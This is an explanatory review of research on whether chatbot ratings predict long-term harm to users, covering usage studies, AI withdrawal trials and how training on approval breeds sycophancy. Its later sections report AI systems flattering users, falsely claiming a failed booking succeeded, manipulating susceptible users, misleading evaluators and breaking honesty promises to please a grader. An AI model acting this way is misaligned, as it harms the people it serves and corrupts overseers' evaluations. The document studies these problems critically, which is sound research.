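Logs can also show where people are wrong about themselves. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how people hand over personal judgments to chatbots. In the paper, a user treats a chatbot as an oracle by asking it to interpret a situation, pass judgment, make a decision or supply the words, rather than asking for help in doing these things. For example, a woman treats the chatbot as an oracle if she asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister, but not if she asks how the quarrel could have looked from her sister's side.

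The researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Participants first ranked the ways they used AI, then uploaded their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages going back as far as December 2022. A language model sorted the messages into four kinds of oracle use and four alternatives.

Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent use, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing among the eight uses. People also tended to underreport oracle use. Asking the chatbot to decide ranked first in the logs but fourth in people's own accounts, while asking it to lay out different considerations ranked second to last in the logs but second in their accounts. When a form of oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48 percent of the time, compared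 with 17 percent for the alternatives.

People then saw a report on their own chats. Nearly everyone accepted it as accurate, and 35 were surprised. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said their use was more than they would ideally want, 25 said it was about right and four said it was too little. When asked to name one change, 19 said they would rely less on the chatbot for answers of this kind.

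Asking people straight after a single chat would probably have missed most of this. The earlier research on phones found that people misremember how much they use their phones, and here people also misjudged how they used a chatbot. One likely reason is that the share of oracle requests in the donated chats rose fairly steadily over almost four years, so no single conversation would have stood out. The chatbot's behaviour may also contribute. In 95,000 prompts from a longitudinal study of flattery, the researchers found that chatbots biased towards one perspective led people to make more oracle requests.

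This evidence has limitations. Of the 932 people who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished, and those willing to upload years of private chats may be unusual. The language model's labels agreed only fairly well with two experts' labels, so some of the apparent self-deception may be misclassification, though that wouldn't obviously push the errors in one direction. The report also divided people's chats into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people like learning that they mostly do the first, though the researchers had tried to avoid implying that either was bad.

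People who ask a chatbot for a verdict don't necessarily follow it. The researchers point out that people's reactions to a coin toss can reveal what they wanted all along, and some people may use a chatbot's answer in the same way. The logs can't distinguish these users from the ones who do as they are told. They also can't show whether the 19 people who planned to rely on chatbots less actually did. Finding that out would require collecting the same people's logs over time.

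## What do panels and withdrawal experiments show about people who already use chatbots?

To see whether people's lives change along with their chatbot use, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and linked their answers to records of how they had used Claude.

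### Claude users six months later

The Chinese technology site Huxiu summarizes the 47-page report in detail in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Respondents rated four aspects of their well-being and answered questions about how deliberately they used AI, such as whether they could control how much they used it.

| Aspect of well-being | Correlation with deliberate use | Change from March to September |
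|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge (knowing what one thinks and why) | 0.36 | None detected |
| Relationships | 0.29 | None detected |
| Feeling capable | 0.21 | Fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | None detected |

How much people used the ordinary Claude app was barely related to any of the four, whether Anthropic counted time, active days or conversations. Even the heaviest 1 percent of users didn't report significantly lower well-being, though the sample included few of them. People who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more often were slightly more satisfied with their lives.

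Deliberate use was a better predictor, but only modestly. Its correlation with self-knowledge was 0.36, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variation. Some people also rate themselves highly on everything, which creates correlations between any two questions where a high score is flattering. When the researchers adjusted for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships held up, but the other two weakened.

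It's also unclear what causes what. Anthropic suggests that people who know their own minds find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend. In both explanations, the person's situation affects how they use AI, rather than the reverse.

The fall in feeling capable is small and could have several causes. It was three times as large among 18- to 24-year-olds (0.27 points), and many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable. The panel has no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the season. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall.

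Nobody tested what the respondents could do. In interviews with 535 of them, 15 percent described a skill that had got worse, yet these people didn't rate their overall ability significantly lower than others rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what they can do with AI as their own ability. If that's right, asking people every six months how capable they feel could miss the loss of a skill for years. The maths students who practised with an ordinary chatbot similarly didn't notice that they had learned less.

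### Who was in the panel

Only 28 percent of the people in the first survey appear in the second. If people who had come to dislike Claude, or whose lives had got worse, were less likely to answer again, the September averages would be too favorable. The panel also began with people who were already using Claude, so it left out anyone who had stopped using chatbots after a bad experience.

The usage records don't rule out a causal link between using Claude and feeling less capable, although 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese press account, claims they do. If heavy use makes people slightly worse off, but people with interesting, well-paid jobs use Claude more, the two could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Comparing each person's change in use with their change in well-being removes fixed differences between people, but not events such as a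 new job, which can change both at once. The usage records also cover only Claude, and a light user of Claude may be a heavy user of another chatbot.

According to the same article, the survey's scales, which Anthropic's researchers wrote themselves, had a reliability of 0.60 to 0.69, where 1 would mean that the questions in a scale were perfectly consistent with each other. That is mediocre, and noisy scales tend to make real associations look weaker than they are.

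Anthropic also has an interest in finding that heavy use does no harm and that how people approach the product matters more, because it sells a chatbot. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and the company did publish some unwelcome results. For example, 8 percent of women's conversations in the spring contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6 percent of men's. By September, the rates had fallen to 1 percent for women and 0.5 percent for men, so the people in the panel were using a noticeably different chatbot by the end.

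### Companions and loneliness

Surveys of people who use chatbots for company are less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

People who said they used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users (0.48, 95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The gap was wider among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Across all users, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being, so a survey that measured only the amount of use would have missed the people who were doing worst.

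Asking people what they used their chatbot for wasn't reliable either. Only 11.8 percent chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among people who donated chats, 93 percent had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

The study can't show that companionship with a chatbot lowers well-being. In the study, people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the app for company. If people use the app because they are lonely, many of its users will be lonely even if it has no effect on them or helps a little.

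Following people for longer helps with this, but only partly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. People who were more engaged with it at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

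The researchers read this as evidence that the app replaces human company. It may, but they measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so the data can't show which came first. For example, a woman who fell out with her sister in March might be lonely by June and spend her evenings on Character.AI by September. The survey would show heavy use, little company and low well-being, all caused by the quarrel. Adjusting for how she felt a year earlier wouldn't help, because the quarrel came later.

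The effect through continued use is also very small. Each additional standard deviation of engagement at the start predicted later well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through this path. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use.

A much larger observational study by OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys to see how people's feelings about ChatGPT relate to their conversations. Studies of this kind that link heavy use to loneliness also can't show that heavy use causes loneliness, however many conversations they include, because lonely people may use ChatGPT more.

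### Two weeks without AI

The most direct way to find out how chatbots affect existing users is to have them stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users, much as earlier researchers had paid people to leave Facebook. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day.

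The control group stopped using AI for a day, so both groups were in a study about giving up AI and should have differed less in their guesses about what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from their phones.

Of these participants, 84 percent used ChatGPT most often to get things done. Only about 3 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these were not people with chatbot companions.

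The table shows the effect of the longer break, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| *During the two weeks* | | |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person contact with other people | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, though the gap between the groups grew |
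| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| *Two weeks after the break ended* | | |
| Loneliness | −0.16 | Yes |
| Feeling competent | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling in control of one's own life | +0.18 | Borderline |
| Mood | +0.08 | No |
| General well-being | +0.07 | No |

Mood and general well-being didn't change detectably during the two weeks either.

An effect of 0.10 is small, and the estimate is imprecise. Judging by the reported p-value, its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a study finds an effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, chance has often made the estimate too large.

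The uneven drop-out is a more serious worry. In the two-week group, 85.9 percent of people completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent in the one-day group. The bonuses may explain the difference, since people got $80 for staying off AI for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If the people who dropped out of the one-day control group were the ones with busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and the long break would look better than it was. The researchers got estimates of similar size in the same direction when they gave more weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out, but this corrects only for differences they had measured.

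Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just gone two weeks without AI may be inclined to think it did them good. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 41.5 percent of the answers described an improvement and 42.3 percent little or no change. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked AI. Only 7.7 percent of the answers explicitly described turning to other people in this way, so it may explain just part of the effect. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention during conversations.

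The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time people said they normally spent with AI each day. This fits the Claude panel, where hours of use poorly predicted how people were doing. It may take years for asking a chatbot to replace asking a colleague, and after that a person might need only a few minutes a day with it.

The rise in how competent people felt is interesting for the same reason, since the Claude panel had found a small fall. But the rise appeared only after people had gone back to AI. They may have felt more competent because they were pleased to have managed without it, rather than because they had regained a skill.

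### What people said about their use afterwards

Two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken the two-week break reported using AI less than the control group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, those in the two-week group had spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the two weeks before the study, but this change didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

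People may have misjudged their use, as they do with phones. They may also have cut down on other AI tools, which the logs didn't include, or the logged use may have varied too much for a sample of 326 people to reveal a real difference. The survey alone would suggest that a two-week break changes people's habits, but the logs don't clearly support that.

If people did go back to their old use, it's odd that they were still less lonely. Perhaps the break led them to renew contacts that they then kept up. But the follow-up lasted only two weeks, and about three in ten participants were missing from it.

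### Harm by displacement

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her sister wants to make their grandmother's soup. She would normally ring her sister for the recipe, but this time she asks a chatbot. It gives her an excellent recipe and she rates the reply 7 out of 7, but the sisters don't speak that evening.

The rating is correct, and a cook's or a safety expert's would be too. Nothing in the conversation is false, flattering or manipulative. If the chatbot did any harm, it was by replacing a phone call the woman would otherwise have made. The transcript can't show that, and even she may not know she would have called. This is harm by displacement, in which using the chatbot takes the place of something that would have been better for the person.

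A higher rating may even go with more displacement. If the chatbot had given a poor recipe, she might have called her sister after all. Better answers would raise the chatbot's scores and make the call less likely. A missed call is also trivial unless the same thing happens week after week, so even a rater who knew about one would have no reason to mark the reply as harmful.

Trials that compare chatbot styles, such as the one by Kirk and colleagues, wouldn't reveal the harm either if all the styles displace the call equally.

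Displacement can also be good for people, because chatbots surely replace some time they would have spent worrying alone. Huxiu reports that in the interviews for the Claude panel, 7 percent of 578 people said they had begun to turn to AI instead of asking others for help, and 5 percent described friction or distance in their relationships because of AI. But 8 percent used it to prepare for conversations with other people, and 48 percent said it had changed nothing.

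### Compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what the person would otherwise have done. He applies this to the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared the effect of a flattering chatbot with that of one instructed to find the user's behaviour unacceptable. Few people thinking about a quarrel would otherwise consult a disapproving chatbot. They'd probably talk to a husband or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than a flattering chatbot does.

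Tappin argues that nobody can call a flattering chatbot harmful overall until they know what it replaces. He doesn't claim to know that friends are more flattering than chatbots, and the experiments can't show whether they are, because they compared chatbots with strangers on a forum and advice columnists.

Two comparisons are easy to confuse here. One sets a flattering chatbot against a neutral one, and the other sets using a chatbot against not using one. They are connected by simple arithmetic:

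effect of flattering chatbot against none = (flattering against neutral) + (neutral against none)

One-time ratings and most trials of chatbot style concern the first term on the right of the equation. Zhao and colleagues measured something close to the effect of using ordinary chatbots compared with using none, so neither kind of evidence can substitute for the other.

To see how much this matters, suppose the following shares of people reconcile within three weeks of a quarrel. The numbers are invented.

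| What the person does after the quarrel | Share who make up |
|---|---|
| Talks to a friend | 60% |
| Talks to a neutral chatbot | 57% |
| Talks to a flattering chatbot | 54% |
| Broods alone | 50% |

The share of people who make up is 3 percentage points lower with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral one. It is also 6 points lower than after talking to a friend, but 4 points higher than after brooding. If half of the chatbot's users would otherwise have talked to a friend and half would have brooded, 55 percent would have made up without any chatbot. The flattering chatbot would then do slight harm on average, lowering the share by 1 point, while the neutral one would raise it by 2 points. If fewer than 40 percent would otherwise have talked to a friend and the rest would have brooded, even the flattering chatbot would do good on average.

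In real experiments, a chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment, published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities didn't reduce it. He makes a similar point about Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built to provide therapy. It improved patients' symptoms over four weeks compared with a waiting list, but waiting for treatment may itself make people feel worse.

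The YouTube experiment and the finding that people feel less lonely without AI can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot may be better company than fifteen minutes of video, while two weeks without one lead people to ask their relatives and colleagues for things. The kinds of use also differed, since one experiment had people chat and the other mostly stopped them from getting help with tasks. But asking people how lonely they felt straight after a chat would have given the opposite answer to taking the chatbot away for two weeks.

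The question also matters for the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative AI that leads people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means with no AI, a different version of the same AI or some other source of advice.

His argument counts against concluding that chatbots make people worse off because one chatbot is worse than another. Comparisons between chatbots are still useful. A company choosing between a flattering version and a neutral one needs that comparison. If the neutral version would have served users better, it would be a poor defence of the flattering one to say that they might otherwise have brooded alone.

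It is also hard to find out what people would have done without chatbots, and this changes as more people use them. Tappin points out that the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from a few hundred people whose friends and colleagues mostly still had it. If a whole office or family gave it up together, there might be more people to talk to, or just more people asking each other for help, so the effect on loneliness could be larger or smaller than the one they found.

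## What happens to a rating once models are trained to score well on it?

Most of the studies so far used ratings to judge a chatbot that already existed. Companies also use ratings to train the next version to write more of the replies people liked. This can make the rating a worse guide to harm, because training also encourages replies that raise the score without helping the user.

### How ratings change a chatbot

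Companies start with a model that has already learned to answer questions from example replies. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works roughly like this:

1. People see two replies to the same message and choose one.
2. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, r. In the usual formula, the chance that people choose reply A over reply B is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 percent.
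3. The chatbot writes new replies, and the reward model scores them.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, then goes back to step 3.

Thumbs-up presses can also feed into step 2. People never read most of the replies in step 3, so if the raters slightly preferred replies that agree with the user, the reward model can apply that preference to every new reply without anyone noticing.

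Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a chatbot's behaviour. In an idealised version of the training,

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(β × r) / Z

Here β is how strongly training favors high scores, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1 and a flattering reply scores 2 points more than a sensible one, training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply over the sensible one by about 7.4. Flattery becomes more common overall if the average of e^(β × r) is higher for flattering replies than for the rest. As β grows, the highest scores dominate that average, so a few flattering replies that raters loved can outweigh many that they disliked.

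### A rating that stops working

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 replies to the woman who quarrelled with her sister. The numbers are invented, and a negative benefit means harm.

| Kind of reply | Number | Rating out of 7 | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Sensible | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| Excellent | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Flattering | 2 | 7 | −2 |

The correlation between rating and benefit is 0.75, so a researcher who studied these replies would conclude that ratings were a good guide to benefit. The flattering replies are also easy to miss. If the chatbot wrote only 30 replies, there would be about a 55 percent chance that none was flattering.

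A simple substitute for training is to have the chatbot write several replies to each message and send only the one with the highest rating. Writing more replies has a similar effect to raising β.

| Replies to choose from | Flattering replies sent | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8% | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 28% | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 73% | 6.7 | −0.6 |

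Choosing the highest-rated of a few replies helps, mainly by removing the confused ones. With 64 replies to choose from, almost every reply sent is either excellent or flattering, and the flattering ones are rated higher but are more harmful. This is one way to produce the surrogate paradox. The raters' standards haven't changed, and a company that tracked only the average rating would see steady progress.

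The result depends on the flattering replies getting the highest rating. If raters gave them a 5, the same selection would nearly eliminate them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and the company recognised this as a possible risk to mental health. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

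Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

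Some of the experts were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and the experts' vague unease, and it followed the test results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

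The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

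It's hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Memory may itself contribute to flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

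After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would also let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch over the model's behaviour even when the A/B test results were good.

### Why the A/B test didn't help

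OpenAI's A/B test randomly assigned real users to different versions of the model, so its finding that they liked the update was probably correct. But the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of these would show that a user had sent her sister an angry message or regretted it a week later.

Meta published a more detailed example in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its chatbot, Meta AI, react with a heart to about one in a thousand replies. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Meta hadn't directly trained any of the ten to win hearts.

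The researchers then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts, and tested each on at least a million user messages.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. Training therefore produced more goodbyes, whether or not the chat had gone well. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a mistaken sense of benefit might matter most.

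The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but the link between hearts and a good conversation weakened. However, the helpfulness score is also only another reward model's estimate of what raters would prefer.

Meta's test was large enough to detect a rise from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. A test of that size could also detect changes in some fairly rare harms, if the company had a way to record them.

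### Earlier warnings

Researchers had seen signs of this problem well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairwise choices from data Anthropic had collected for training. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's views. This was one of the best predictors of their choices, although no single feature changed a reply's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

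The researchers then tested the preference model for Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45 percent of the time. Optimising for the model's scores by picking the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy, but optimising for them through reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Some sycophancy was there before reinforcement learning began, so ratings can't be its only cause.

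Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training also makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. People had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it wrote. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's work after it was trained, though the work was barely more likely to be correct. The share of wrong work they accepted rose by 24 points for the story questions and 18 points for the programs.

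This result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they fixed this in one setup and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They didn't repeat the part with human judges.

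Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That's a fair point about raters, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot should be missing the text it needs. The experiment mainly shows that a model that can't learn to answer correctly can still learn to sound correct. Someone who rates advice about a quarrel after hearing only one side may create similar conditions.

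The critics don't dispute the general danger. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped demonstrate it in an experiment that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users (Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The chatbot learned to tell users that a simulated flight booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage things like drug use if the user rewarded that. Even when only 2 percent of users were open to such manipulation, the chatbot learned to pick them out and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

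An average rating would be almost useless for finding those 2 percent, and standard tests for sycophancy often didn't reveal the problem either. But the researchers had written the susceptible users' backgrounds to make them seem gullible or dependent. Susceptible real users may be harder to identify, and nobody knows how many would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves.

### Does the problem persist?

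In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with real people. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot using ratings from a language model that played the customer. The simulated customer rated the chat immediately for one version, and for the other only after finding out whether the product met its needs. Then 200 people each used one version to choose from an imaginary shop, and rated the chatbot before and after learning what they had bought.

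| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. With the chatbot trained on later ratings, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better choices. There was no significant link with the other, so the same question, put to similar people, was informative about only one chatbot. This is easy to show in a shop, because the chatbot could see product details that the customer couldn't, and the customer soon found out the truth. It would be harder to show after a quarrel, where the truth may never come out.

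*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a similar pattern with simulated social media audiences. Training for approval raised engagement by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Other recent work suggests that reward models favour flattery on some questions but not others. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, replies that agreed with the error scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the error on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

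Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined how people chose between replies. In Anthropic's data, the reply people chose was more agreeable than the one they rejected 35.5 percent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because people often chose agreement when the user was right.

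The results were less reassuring for questions about quarrels. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether training on ratings makes models flatter users therefore seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the pull toward agreement is stronger when people rate replies to their own messages, because they share whatever mistake the message contains. If they are right, a user's own ratings are worse than a stranger's for training, even though they better predict what that user will do.

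### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever its developers or users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

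| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. A good score for a model like this is weak evidence of how it will behave when there is no sign that it will be graded, or when the grader can't see the harm.

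The graders in this experiment were automated, and the training run left out safety training by design, so these weren't the models that people use. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would treat human raters the same way. But it does suggest that more training of this kind could make test results less trustworthy, even if the test stays the same.

### What developers do about it

Companies rarely train on ratings alone. OpenAI also rewards correct answers, safety and compliance with its written rules, the Model Spec. Meta's moderate version kept most of its helpfulness score and had no obvious problem with repeated goodbyes, so a small weight on user approval may be fairly safe. The preference model tested in the Claude logs study barely changed the share of disempowering replies.

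Training a model against written rules can also increase inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had automated judges reward a small model for values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose as likely to encourage flattery. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the judges' instructions gave those values less emphasis. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires a reliable way to detect that agreement, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

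One sign of progress is that clearly sycophantic replies to the Claude users in Anthropic's survey fell sharply. Because that fall occurred in real conversations, it is better evidence than a score on a test that developers may have trained for. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into their training, the chatbot did better on safety tests but still manipulated susceptible users almost as much as before.

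## How can a short study be made to predict better?

A company that releases a new model every few months can't follow users for a year before each release. But researchers can design short studies that measure something closer to the harm, and they can check one-time ratings against a few longer studies.

### Measuring something closer to the harm

| Change | Gap it closes | Evidence for it | Cost |
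|---|---|---|---|
| People discuss a problem of their own | They react differently to an imaginary quarrel | In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery reduced willingness to make amends less than half as much in live chats as in vignettes | Every quarrel is different, and nobody knows who was right |
| Researchers find out whether people apologised | Many people don't do what they intend | In the experiments Webb and Sheeran reviewed, behaviour changed about half as much as intentions | A follow-up, and some false reports |
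| People rate the chat again days later and say whether they regret what they did | They gave the first rating before they knew the outcome | In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, only the later ratings differed much between the two chatbots | Delay and drop-out |
| People take a test of knowledge or skill | They can't tell what they have failed to learn | Maths students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam without noticing | Someone has to write a good test, and many questions have no right answer |
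| The study includes extra vulnerable people | An average hides harm to a small group | A chatbot trained on simulated users' feedback manipulated the susceptible 2 percent and treated nearly everyone else properly | Careful screening, and strict ethical limits |

Researchers can message participants a week later to ask whether they apologised. They could also invite participants to paste in the message they sent, which would rely less on memory, but the person who received it hasn't agreed to be in a study.

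The best follow-up question may be a plain one about the outcome. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities discussed how to predict long-term effects from short experiments. The experts agreed that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a predictor. To predict how a change will affect daily visits in six months, a platform does fairly well by counting daily visits this week. In the quarrel example, researchers could ask "Are you two speaking again?" after three days, as well as how good the chatbot was.

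The experts also thought that effects rarely change direction over time. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision. But changes to content quality were an exception. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Flattery may be more like clickbait than like the changes Netflix typically tests, because it can make a reply more appealing without making it better. The experts were mostly predicting use and revenue, which can rise while users come to harm.

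People can regret a decision only if they know it went badly, so researchers who ask about regret should also ask what happened.

Including a larger share of vulnerable people can reveal effects that a random sample would miss. Suppose 2 percent of users are especially vulnerable, and flattery lowers the share who reconcile by 20 percentage points among them and by 1 point among everyone else. A random sample of 800 would contain about 16 vulnerable people, far too few to detect even a 20-point effect. A study with 400 vulnerable people would very probably detect it. To estimate the average effect on all users, the researchers would weight each group's effect by its share of users, which gives 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1, or about 1.4 points.

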